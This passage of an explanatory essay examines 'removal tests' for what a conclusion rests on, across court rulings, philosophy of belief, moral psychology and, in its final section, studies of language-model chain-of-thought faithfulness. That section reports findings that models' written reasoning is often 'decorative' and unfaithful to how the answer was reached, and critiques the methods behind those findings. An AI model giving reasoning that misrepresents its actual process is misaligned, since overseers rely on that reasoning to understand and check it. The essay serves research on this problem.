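- He had a criminal record involving rape.
- The woman had described the clothes that the police wanted to find.

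The court found this sufficient and upheld his conviction. But it overstated the last item, writing that the woman had described the clothes "as being worn by defendant". In the affidavit, she had described the clothes of an "unknown" man. The detectives' claim that Franks wore such clothes appeared only in the deleted paragraphs, so the court assumed a link it had removed. The other five items may well have been enough for probable cause, but the sixth added less than the court thought.

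Under *Franks*, the judges had to decide whether the remaining text was enough to support the warrant. They didn't ask what had persuaded the magistrate, who may have signed it mainly because of the clothes.

Delaware argued that any error was harmless because the jury would have convicted Franks without the evidence from his apartment. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore had to consider what the jury would have done. Franks admitted having sex with the woman but said that she had consented and that there had been no knife. The prosecution had shown the jury a knife from his kitchen, and the Court could not be confident that the jury would have reached the same verdict without it.

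### Adding what the officer left out

An officer can also mislead a magistrate by omission, and deleting false statements won't reveal this. For example, the remark Franks made after his arrest looks like a guilty slip in the affidavit. But in the U.S. Supreme Court's fuller account, he allegedly told the officer that he thought the officer had said her name, and that he didn't know her. This is much less incriminating, since he may have misheard the other woman's name.

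Courts have adapted *Franks* to omissions by adding the missing fact and asking whether the affidavit would still show probable cause. *Veracity Challenges in Colorado* explains that defendants in that state can attack important omissions as well as false statements, because leaving out facts the officer knew can make the rest misleading. In South Carolina's *State v. Missouri*, police found a man standing over a sink that contained crack cocaine, but the state's Court of Appeals reversed the trial judge's decision to admit the evidence, holding that the magistrate had needed the omitted information to judge probable cause.

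A court can delete only the statements an affidavit contains, but an officer could always have added more. In a Delaware drug case, the defendant complained that police had left out important facts, including that detectives had not stopped and questioned the alleged buyers to confirm that they had bought drugs. In *United States v. Colkley* (1990), a federal appeals court set a demanding standard for such complaints. A complaint succeeds only if the officer omitted the fact to mislead the magistrate, or with reckless disregard for whether the omission would mislead, and if including the fact would have defeated probable cause. It isn't enough that the magistrate might have found the fact relevant.

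### Would the employer have done the same anyway?

Fred Doyle was an untenured teacher in an Ohio school district. In February 1971, he told a radio station about a memorandum on how teachers should dress, and the station reported it as news. About a month later, the school board followed the superintendent's recommendation not to renew his contract. The superintendent's letter accused Doyle of a lack of tact and gave two examples: the radio call and obscene gestures he had made to students in the cafeteria. Doyle had also called students "sons of bitches" and argued with cafeteria staff about how much spaghetti they had served him.

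The trial judge held that the constitutional right to free speech protected the call. Because the call had played a "substantial part" in the board's decision, he ordered the board to reinstate Doyle with back pay. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). The justices agreed that the Constitution protected the call, but thought the judge's rule could leave an employee better off than if he had said nothing. Under that rule, a teacher who was about to lose his job for other reasons could save it by phoning a radio station.

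The Court instead required the employee to show first that his conduct was protected and that it was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The employer can then defeat the claim by showing that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without that conduct.

Testing whether the remaining grounds support the decision on paper would be useless here, because Doyle had no tenure and the board could lawfully have let him go without any reason, even if he had never called the radio station. The Court wanted to know what the board *would* have done. That question is about the board's conduct, so the evidence can come from outside its letter of explanation.

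When the case went back, the trial judge decided on the original record that, because of the other incidents, the board still would not have renewed Doyle's contract. The Sixth Circuit let this finding stand in *Doyle v. Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education* (1982) because it was not clearly wrong. The court cited the gestures and the insult to students, although the superintendent had not mentioned the insult in his letter.

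This is fairly weak evidence of what the board would have done. The incidents show that it had other reasons not to rehire Doyle, but not that it would have acted on them. A renewal decision that the board made between the incidents and the radio call would be a better comparison, but there wasn't one, because Doyle's last contract ran from 1969 to 1971 and the incidents began in early 1970. The board also declined to rehire nine other teachers that year, but neither appeal judgment compares their records with his.

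### Changing one thing at a time

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to fire someone "because of" their sex. Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker for Clayton County, Georgia, lost his job soon after he joined a gay softball league. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that firing someone merely for being gay or transgender violates this law. Writing for the majority, Justice Neil Gorsuch applied the but-for test, which he described as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

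Gorsuch stressed that an event can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light, another fails to signal a turn, and they collide, both mistakes may be but-for causes. Similarly, an employer who fires women who support the Yankees, but not men who do, fires them because of their sex, even though a woman who supported another team would keep her job. The employer can't escape liability by pointing to the women's support for the Yankees.

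In both examples the outcome needs *both* causes, so removing either one prevents it. But if the causes are redundant, so that the radio call and Doyle's other conduct would each have been enough to end his employment, neither was a but-for cause. Congress partly addressed this problem in 1991 by letting employees win under Title VII if they show that sex or another protected trait was a motivating factor, even if it was not a but-for cause. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, a court can still declare that the employer broke the law, but can't order damages or reinstatement. Some legal theorists prefer the NESS test, under which a cause need only be a necessary part of some sufficient set of conditions.

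Gorsuch's main example shows how hard it can be to change only one thing. An employer has two employees who are attracted to men, one a man and the other a woman, and fires only the man. Gorsuch reasons that they differ only in their sex, so sex is a but-for cause. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objects that they also differ in sexual orientation, which may be the employer's only concern. He adds two more employees to the example:

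| Employee | Attracted to | Orientation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Gay | Fired |
| Woman | Men | Straight | Kept |
| Woman | Women | Gay | Fired |
| Man | Women | Straight | Kept |

The gay man in the top row loses his job. If we change his sex but keep his attraction to men, we get the straight woman, who keeps her job. If we change his sex but keep his orientation, we get the gay woman, who loses hers. So sex is a but-for cause in the first comparison but not in the second.

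Neither comparison changes only one thing. A person's sex and the sex they are attracted to together determine their orientation, so we can't change one of the three without changing another. The but-for test doesn't specify which to hold fixed. Gorsuch argues that employers can't avoid the law by relabeling their reasons. He cites a company that allegedly refused to hire mothers of young children but hired fathers. The company could accurately have described its policy as being about motherhood, but it still treated women worse partly because of their sex. Alito replies that an employer could reject every applicant who ticks a box marked "homosexual" without knowing whether any of them is a man or a woman. Their disagreement is about what the law forbids, and a tester has to settle that before choosing the comparison.

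### Who has to prove it

What an earlier case decided is a question of law, so nobody has to prove it when applying Wambaugh's test. The lawyers argue about it, and the later court reads the earlier judgment and decides.

Under *Franks*, the burden is on the defendant, because courts presume that an affidavit is valid. The U.S. Supreme Court took seriously the concern that routine hearings would strain trial courts and that defendants would use them to find out the prosecution's evidence or the names of informants. But it refused to ban challenges altogether, because the magistrate hears only from the police, often in a hurry, and cannot know what the suspect could say to contradict them.

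Under *Mt. Healthy*, the burden of proof moves to the employer once the employee shows that protected conduct was a motivating factor. In *NLRB v. Transportation Management* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court approved a similar rule for employers who punish union activity. The Court thought the employer should fairly bear the risk that nobody could separate the lawful motive from the unlawful one, because the employer's own wrongdoing had created that risk. The employer is also likely to have better evidence of its own reasons.

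The burden of proof doesn't always shift to the defendant. A few months before *Bostock*, the Supreme Court decided *Comcast*, which involved a claim of race discrimination under a civil rights law of 1866. According to the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*, the Court held that the plaintiff must prove but-for causation and that this burden stays the same throughout the lawsuit. If the evidence about what would have happened without the unlawful reason is evenly balanced, an employee who has proved a motivating factor wins under *Mt. Healthy*, but a plaintiff loses under *Comcast*.

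## Removing a reason from a person's case for a belief

Anna and Barry have equally high marks on the papers and exams for a philosophy course, and both believe they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her marks, but Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Ye uses these two students in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* to show that people can have equally good evidence for a belief without being equally justified in holding it.

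Philosophers call the link between Anna's marks and her belief the *epistemic basing relation*. A belief is based on a reason when the person holds the belief for that reason. A removal test seems an obvious way to detect this. If the teacher announced that all the marks were wrong, Anna should lose her confidence and Barry should keep his. The *dispositional* account described in *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) defines basing in almost these terms. On this account, someone bases a belief on a reason when she would tend to revise or give up the belief if she lost the reason.

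### Reasons as causes

Most theories of basing are causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* says that a reason can cause a belief to form, or it can sustain the belief afterwards, as a rope holds up a hanging plant. Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia have forgotten where they learned it. The reason that first convinced them no longer sustains the belief, so a tester who questions them today can't remove that reason and can at best find out what sustains the belief now.

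A belief can have causes that aren't reasons for it. In an example by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, gets flustered and spills hot tea on his leg. He then believes that his leg hurts. He would not have had this belief if he hadn't seen Sylvia, so seeing her passes the removal test, but it isn't his reason for thinking that his leg hurts.

The test can also miss a real reason when the person has another sufficient one. The encyclopedia compares a belief with two sufficient reasons to a table that would stand on its four corner legs or on a fifth leg in the middle. Someone with two such reasons holds the belief for both, but would still hold it after losing either. The dispositional account works here only if losing one reason makes her less confident, and a tester who asks "Do you still believe it?" will miss the drop in confidence.

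Kevin McCain (2012) proposed a causal account that deals with both problems. Roughly, a person bases a belief on a set of reasons when:

- each reason in the set is an actual and direct cause of the belief; and
- the set would keep the belief in place even if all the belief's other direct causes stopped working.

Seeing Sylvia fails the first condition because it caused the belief about the leg only by way of the spilled tea. The second condition tests sufficiency. To apply it to Anna, we would remove her hopes and her friends' encouragement, and see whether she still held her belief on the basis of her marks alone. Nobody can do this to a real person, but a tester should try to approximate it. A drawback of the account is that if Sally infers *q* from *p*, and then *t* from *q*, she doesn't base her belief in *t* on *p*, since *p* is not a direct cause. McCain replies that her belief in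 *t* still depends on *p*.

### Lehrer's lawyer

Keith Lehrer challenged causal theories in 1971 with a story about a superstitious lawyer. The evidence shows that the lawyer's client committed seven gruesome murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, and his reading of them convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves the same thing. He can see that the argument is correct. But, like everyone else, he badly wants to believe that one man killed all eight victims, and only his faith in the cards, not the argument, can overcome that desire.

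| What we take away | Does he still believe his client is innocent? |
|---|---|
| The argument | Yes, because of the cards |
| The cards | No, because his desire blocks the argument |
| The cards and the desire | Yes, because of the argument |

Lehrer thought the argument could give the lawyer knowledge of his client's innocence. If that is right, and knowledge has to rest on a good reason, someone can base a belief on a reason that neither produced nor sustains it. The removal test would miss such a reason. Alvin Goldman was not convinced, saying that it seems wrong to call the lawyer's belief justified if the lawyer holds it solely because of the cards.

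Lehrer and Goldman can agree on every row of the table, but they disagree about whether the lawyer's belief is justified, which a removal test can't settle. The test does show that if he explained his belief by presenting only the argument, his explanation would be unfaithful, however good the argument was.

Marshall Swain wanted to accept Lehrer's judgment about the lawyer without giving up the idea that reasons are causes. He proposed that a belief can also rest on a *pseudo-overdeterminant*, a reason that didn't cause the belief but would have done so in the absence of the actual causes. More exactly, a reason *c* is a pseudo-overdeterminant of a belief *e* when:

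- *c* did not cause *e*; and
- if none of the actual causes of *e* had occurred, but *c* and *e* had occurred anyway, then *c* would have caused *e*.

A removal test checks whether the belief survives, but Swain's definition has us assume that it does. If the lawyer still believed in his client's innocence without the cards, his desire to blame the client must have gone too, because otherwise it would have blocked the belief. With the desire gone, the argument would have convinced him. So Swain's definition corresponds to the bottom row of the table, while removing only the cards corresponds to the middle row, where the belief disappears.

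Joseph Tolliver objected that Swain's definition counts some beliefs as reasons when they are not. A physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length, not the reverse. She also knows how to calculate the length from the period. If she had both beliefs without having measured anything, Tolliver argues, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain would then have to say that she bases her belief about the length on her belief about the period. Swain could reply that the student would need to make a new inference to get from the period to the length, and that his definition should not allow her to make one.

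The pendulum also shows how a conclusion can end up supporting its own source. Suppose the student learns that her tape measure was faulty. She crosses out the length but forgets to cross out the period she calculated from it. If she later calculates the length from that period, she will get the old figure back. A tester who saw only the final figure might think the measurement had never mattered.

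### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Psychologists have found that people often keep a belief after losing the evidence that led them to it, a tendency called *belief perseverance*. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments on it, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates in all. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and then received false feedback on how well they had done. According to *Belief Perseverance*, on the website Changing Minds, the experimenters told them they had got 10, 17 or 24 out of 25 right.

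The experimenters then admitted that they had fixed the scores in advance and assigned them at random. The participants still kept their impressions of their own ability. In the second experiment, other students watched both the task and the debriefing, and they too kept their impressions of the person they had watched.

The experimenters had assigned the scores at random, so a lasting difference between the students who "succeeded" and those who "failed" must have come from the scores. A careless tester might miss this and conclude that the scores had played no part, because the students kept their beliefs after the scores were taken away. To find out whether a reason caused a belief, we should compare people who received the reason with people who didn't. Withdrawing the reason later tests only whether the belief still needs it.

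Ross and colleagues suggest that biased explanations may sustain the beliefs. For instance, a student who hears that she did well might remember that her friends often confide in her and decide that she must be a good judge of people. When she learns that the score was fake, she still has the memory and her interpretation of it. This would also explain why a longer debriefing, in which the experimenters described the process of perseverance itself, worked better and generally eliminated the students' false beliefs about themselves. A student who knows how she came to collect supporting memories has a reason to distrust them as well as the score.

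### Moral dumbfounding

In *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a well-known study of moral judgment, interviewers tried to take away all of a person's reasons. The study used a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who sleep together once while on vacation. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked students whether this was OK and challenged the reasons given by those who said no. If a student mentioned the risk of inbreeding, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. If a student said the siblings would suffer emotionally, the interviewer replied that the story ruled this out.

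Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that 20 per cent of about thirty students at first thought what the siblings did was OK, and 32 per cent did by the end. Many of the others said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Jonathan Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*, the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons. He argues that a flash of disgust produces the judgment, and that people look for reasons only afterwards.

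This follows from the experiment only if the interviewers really removed the students' reasons. Royzman and colleagues argue that they didn't, because readers may not believe a story that says nobody was harmed. When 24 students rated how believable parts of the story were, from 0 (not believable) to 100, they gave an average of 83 to the siblings keeping their secret, 25 to the claim that sex would not damage the relationship, and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. Belief perseverance makes this less surprising. If people keep beliefs that experimenters have openly discredited, they may also keep believing that incest is harmful after an interviewer assures them that no harm was done.

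In their second study, the psychologists interviewed 28 students and tried to produce dumbfounding themselves. Of the 21 who condemned the siblings, none changed their verdict. After the interviewer said that no harm had occurred or would occur, the average number of reasons they chose from a list of five fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Fifteen students said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. But all 21 said they could not believe the sex would have no bad consequences.

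Many students even withdrew reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't affect. Someone who condemns drunk driving because it *could* kill people doesn't have to change her mind when a driver gets home safely. Seventeen students had given reasons that didn't depend on actual harm either, saying that the siblings took a risk or broke a moral rule. Fifteen of them withdrew at least one such reason after hearing that no harm had occurred. The interview had changed the students' answers far more than their beliefs. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most students who could explain it said that they had felt under pressure, or thought they were supposed to answer as if the story were harmless.

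In their third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students and looked for those who really had no reason. Only 14 believed both that the siblings had caused no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews:

- one withdrew her condemnation;
- one gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable;
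- one explained that he had only meant that other people disapprove; and
- one kept both his principle and his condemnation, and so counted as dumbfounded.

Royzman and colleagues report this as a rate of 1 in 53, or about 2 per cent. But 39 of the 53 still had a reason, so they could never have counted as dumbfounded. The rate should be based on the 14 who had none, a very small group. The student who gave up her principle is also a problem for their view. When her principle and her judgment conflicted, she changed the principle, as we would expect if the judgment had never rested on it.

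The study also doesn't show that the other students condemned the siblings *because* they believed in the harm. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm from wrongness, as they might infer from someone's tiredness that she has been working too hard. But they argue that a student who sincerely believes in the harm has a reason to disapprove, wherever that belief came from. A student can have that reason without disapproving because of it, though, just as Barry's good evidence that he will get an A isn't why he believes he will.

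McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2019) argue in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that agreeing with a reason is weak evidence that a judgment rests on it. In their first study, they excluded only participants who both agreed with a reason and had mentioned it in their own words. In later studies, they also checked whether people applied their reasons about harm consistently to other cases, and few did. With these stricter rules for what counts as a person's reason, they again found dumbfounding.

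*Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found that 20 and 16 per cent of participants in two versions of the task admitted to having no reasons. Including people who only made unsupported declarations such as "It's just wrong" raised the rates to 32 and 24 per cent. At the time, no peer-reviewed journal had published the original dumbfounding study, and nobody had directly replicated it. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also found dumbfounded responses in samples from outside the West.

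The higher rates are harder to interpret because "It's just wrong" may be a short way of giving a reason. Six of the students Royzman and colleagues interviewed first made statements like "It's immoral", but all six appealed to a moral rule when the interviewer asked them to elaborate.

Each side's method of deciding who still has a reason can go wrong. If we count every reason that people agree with, we may include some they adopted after making the judgment. If we count only those they can put into words and apply consistently, we may exclude real reasons that they express badly. A better experiment would change what some people believe about the harm, check that their belief had changed, and then ask for their verdict. The interviewers tried to change this belief by arguing against it, but this had little effect.

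Other researchers have added reasons instead of removing them. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas, then showed them reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. People who saw only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than those who saw only reasons on their own side, but the difference was small. They all still had their original reasons while they read the new ones, so this doesn't show that the original reasons didn't matter. Teaching can have more effect. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, attribute the change to students relying less on intuition when they judge. Rebutting their reasons one at a time may not reduce that reliance.

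### Explaining a choice you did not make

All these studies rely on people to report their own reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested such reports by changing the choice people had to explain. They showed 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

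Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including swaps that people claimed to have noticed only when asked afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out that people had noticed but were afraid to say so.

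The researchers call this *choice blindness*. Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. That feature can't have been their reason. Others mentioned something true only of the face they had chosen, so at least part of their original reason remained. Many answers were too general to classify because they fitted either face.

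Johansson and colleagues also compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. So a detailed and confident explanation may still be invented, though this doesn't prove that people invent their reasons for real choices too. The findings also create a problem for a theory of basing that Bondy mentions, on which a person's reasons for a belief are the ones they would give if asked to defend it. By that standard, dark hair could be a participant's reason for preferring a blonde.

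### True rejections and cruxes

Outside the laboratory, people usually run the removal test by asking someone whether they would still hold a belief without a given reason. In the 2008 essay *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, discusses critics who dismissed his ideas, saying he has no PhD. He asks whether they would accept the ideas if he got one. If they would just raise another objection, the missing degree is not their *true rejection*, and he would waste years earning a PhD to persuade them.

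The Center for Applied Rationality, an American non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, uses the same idea to make disagreements more productive. A *crux* for a belief is another belief whose loss would change the person's mind about the first. In a technique called *double crux*, two people who disagree look for one claim that is a crux for both. Suppose Maya thinks that schools should require uniforms and Tom thinks they shouldn't. They search for a claim that meets three conditions:

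1. Maya accepts the claim and Tom rejects it.
2. If Maya came to reject it, she would stop supporting uniforms.
3. If Tom came to accept it, he would start supporting them.

The claim might be that uniforms stop rich and poor pupils from judging each other by their clothes. Maya and Tom can then look for evidence for or against it, which should be easier than arguing about uniforms in general.

If Maya has two reasons that are each enough for her, neither is a crux. She may also think uniforms save parents money, and would support them for that reason alone. Tom could then refute her claim about rich and poor pupils without changing her mind, although it was one of her real reasons. In that case, she should look for a pair of beliefs and ask whether losing both would change her mind.

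When Maya names a crux, she is predicting that she would change her mind, which is weaker evidence than an actual change. Her prediction relies on the same self-knowledge as her original explanation, so an error in one is likely to appear in the other. She may also fail to foresee the reasons she would find once she needed them. A student in the suicide-note experiment would probably have predicted that a fake score could not affect her opinion of herself. And calling herself open-minded in a friendly conversation is easy, whereas giving up her view might be embarrassing.

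It is also hard to imagine losing a belief without imagining other changes. If Maya asks herself what she would think if uniforms made no difference between rich and poor pupils, she may picture a school where pupils have stopped caring about clothes altogether. In that school, other arguments for uniforms would be weaker too. But if a well-run trial found no effect, pupils would still tease each other about their clothes, and her other arguments would be as strong as before.

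An actual change of mind can also mislead. Rehren (2020) compared people's moral judgments at different times and found changes that were hard to explain as people reconsidering in light of reasons. If Maya changes her mind a month after reading about the trial, she might have changed it even without reading about it. To check her forecast, she could write down her crux and how confident she is that schools should require uniforms, look at the evidence, and record her confidence again immediately. If the evidence refutes the crux and her confidence doesn't change, her forecast was wrong, and she should look for what else is sustaining the belief.

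## Removing a step from a language model's written reasoning

Maya can't forget one of her reasons for wanting uniforms in order to see what she would think without it, but a tester can give a language model its own reasoning with a sentence missing and ask for the answer again:

1. Ask the model a question, have it reason in writing, and record its answer.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences.
3. Delete one sentence and leave the others as they were.
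4. Show the model the question and the edited reasoning, and ask for the final answer only.
5. Put the sentence back, move on to the next one, and count how many deletions changed the answer.

In line 4, the tester asks for only the answer, because a model that can write more reasoning may write the missing sentence again.

### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

The first large study of this kind altered the reasoning in other ways. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model from the AI company Anthropic on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question says that 30 per cent of Huhulians own a TV, and that 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians have at least four? The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers altered such reasoning in four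 ways:

- **Truncation.** They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, or before the first, and asked for the answer.
- **Inserted mistakes.** A second model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the first model continued from there.
- **Paraphrase.** A model reworded the reasoning, in case the exact wording carried hidden information.
- **Filler.** They replaced all the reasoning with dots, in case the model only benefited from having more text to process before it answered.

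The filler didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. So neither the extra processing nor the exact wording seemed to explain why reasoning helped. Results from the other two tests varied widely by type of question. The scores in this table show how often the answer changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

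| Questions | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, and on text completion it lowered accuracy. A removal test measures whether the reasoning affects the answer, not whether it improves accuracy.

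The Huhulian question shows how multiple-choice answers can hide an effect. When the inserted mistake changed 24 per cent to 20 per cent, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not one of the options. It chose 4.67 per cent, although its original answer, 7.2 per cent, was nearer. Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the nearest option in such cases. If it had done so here, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have missed that it had followed the mistake. A model may also keep its original answer because it noticed the mistake and corrected it.

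Smaller models often relied on their reasoning more than larger ones did, and models relied on it less for easier addition problems. This is probably because a model depends on written steps when it can't do the task without them. That also fits the table, where the model relied most on its reasoning for algebra, its worst subject, and least for easy science questions.

Later researchers have tested the whole chain of thought by replacing it with filler. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, studied cases where a hint in the question had changed a model's answer but the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Another common test classes all such reasoning as unfaithful. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one. In those cases, the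 answer depended on the reasoning even though the reasoning had left out the hint.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, apply the removal test to single sentences. Their paper is a preprint, so readers should not assume that other researchers have reviewed it. The first version covers ten models and four tasks: judging whether reviews are positive or negative, solving grade-school maths problems, sorting news articles by topic and answering medical exam questions. Each model faces three tests:

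- **Deletion.** Remove one sentence and see whether the answer changes. The share of deletions that change it is the *necessity rate*.
- **Single step.** Show one sentence without the others and see whether the model gives its original answer. The share of sentences that pass is the *sufficiency rate*.
- **Shuffle.** Put the sentences in a random order, three times, and see whether the answer changes.

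Testing reasoning with *n* sentences therefore takes 2*n* + 3 runs. Basu and Chakraborty put the cost at one or two dollars for each model and task.

One of their maths problems is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make? Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote two lines:

1. 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs remaining.
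2. 9 × $2 = $18.

Deleting either line left the answer at $18, so the necessity rate was zero. But if we delete line 1, the model can copy $18 from line 2. If we delete line 2, the model only has to double 9, because the price is still in the question.

The single-step test adds almost nothing when the reasoning has only two lines. Deleting one line leaves the other on its own, so both tests show the model the same text with slightly different instructions. Claude's maths answers averaged 2.8 sentences, so this must have happened fairly often.

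The shuffle test is weak too. Randomly shuffling two lines leaves their order unchanged half the time, and all three shuffles leave it unchanged one time in eight. Even in reverse order, the lines still contain the answer.

The deletion test is more informative when the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty also tested Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. Without the subtraction, it answered $32, which is what Janet would make if she sold all 16 eggs. The wrong answer shows that the model had been relying on the written subtraction.

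These are some of the results from the first version:

| Model | Task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Medical questions | 1.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Maths | 4.8% | 88.7% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Reviews | 37.1% | 60.7% | 89.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | News topics | 38.6% | 41.1% | 66.7% |

Most of the results resemble those for Claude and GPT-5.4. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that the model reaches its answer some other way and the steps only make the answer look reasoned. On maths, however, six small models had an average necessity rate of 55 per cent.

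### Is the reasoning decorative?

The low necessity rates show that these models rarely need any particular sentence when they have the question and the other sentences. The rates don't establish the much stronger claim that the models never used the sentences.

In every test, the prompt still includes the question. Even the single-step prompt for reviews, which tells the model to answer "based ONLY on" one sentence, contains the review itself. A model that can judge the review unaided will give the right answer whichever sentence we show it.

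To find out what the sentence adds, we need a run with the question and no reasoning. If Claude gave its original answer to 88 per cent of the medical questions in that run, its sufficiency rate of 88.9 per cent would mean that a single sentence makes almost no difference. If it gave its original answer to only 40 per cent, single sentences would be making a large difference. The first version has no such run. The later version adds one but lists no result from it for Claude on the medical questions, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Lanham and colleagues made this comparison by also cutting the reasoning off before its first sentence.

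The remaining text may also contain the answer. In the paper's main medical example, Claude writes eleven steps, and the last ends with "Answer: B". If the tester deletes one of the first ten steps and leaves those words in, the model only has to repeat them.

Even if Claude could answer every question unaided, it may still have used its reasoning the first time, as the loan officer may have used the missed payments. Basu and Chakraborty consider this possibility. Perhaps a model has several routes to its answer, and a deletion only makes it switch to another. They give two reasons to doubt this:

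- A real line of reasoning would combine at least two observations, but one sentence is usually enough to recover the answer.
- Some of the routes should depend on the order of the sentences, but shuffling GPT-5.4's reasoning about reviews changed its answer in only 0.1 per cent of trials.

They conclude that the models probably match patterns from single cues, though they accept that this is not a proof.

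Neither reason applies to the reviews. GPT-5.4 judged the review "very, very slow" to be negative, and wrote that "slow" emphasizes a flaw and that the tone is critical. These are independent reasons to call the review negative. Similarly, a juror might have convicted Ms Goodbody on the word of any one of the three witnesses who placed her at the corner, heard in any order, and still have relied on all of them.

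The question includes the relevant facts in every run, so the model never has to work from one sentence alone. This weakens the argument even for maths and medicine, where it should work better because a good answer often combines several facts.

Basu and Chakraborty also note that they may have overestimated how much reasoning is decorative, because a model could use its written steps and an internal shortcut at the same time. They tested only whole sentences, used one style of prompt, and couldn't test answers that came without reasoning. In the first version of the paper, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered 62 per cent of the medical questions with only a letter, so its necessity rate of 1.2 per cent covers only the minority of answers that it explained.

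To support their conclusion, they measured *attention*, or how much a model draws on each part of the text, in two small models. They say that attention to the reasoning falls more steeply in the later stages of processing when the reasoning is decorative. This holds for Qwen3-0.6B, but their figures for Qwen3-8B show the opposite. Its attention fell more on reviews (35 per cent) than on maths (23 per cent), although its necessity rate was also higher on reviews (15 per cent) than on maths (5 per cent).

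Several of the ten main models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, have public weights (the numbers a trained network uses to compute its output), so researchers could also examine their internal computations. The first version also wrongly says that none of the ten has public weights.

### High necessity rates can be errors

The later version covers sixteen models and six tasks, adding questions on common sense and school science. Its results are more mixed. OpenAI's o4-mini has necessity rates of 74 to 88 per cent on five of the six tasks, which would suggest that it relies heavily on its written steps. Other models that the first version left out also have high rates.

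But an unreliable test can produce high rates too. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options every time. After a deletion, it will give a different answer 75 per cent of the time, and a single sentence will "recover" its original answer 25 per cent of the time. Several results in the later version look very much like this:

| Model | Task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
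| Random guessing | Any with four options | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Medical questions | 73.2% | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | News topics | 75.8% | 24.7% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | News topics | 84.0% | 20.0% | 78.4% |

Nemotron's figures are almost the same as random guessing would produce, so they are no evidence that it used its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's figures are odder. It classified most articles correctly, but when it saw the same article with one sentence of reasoning removed, it kept its answer only 16 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have matched its original answer more often.

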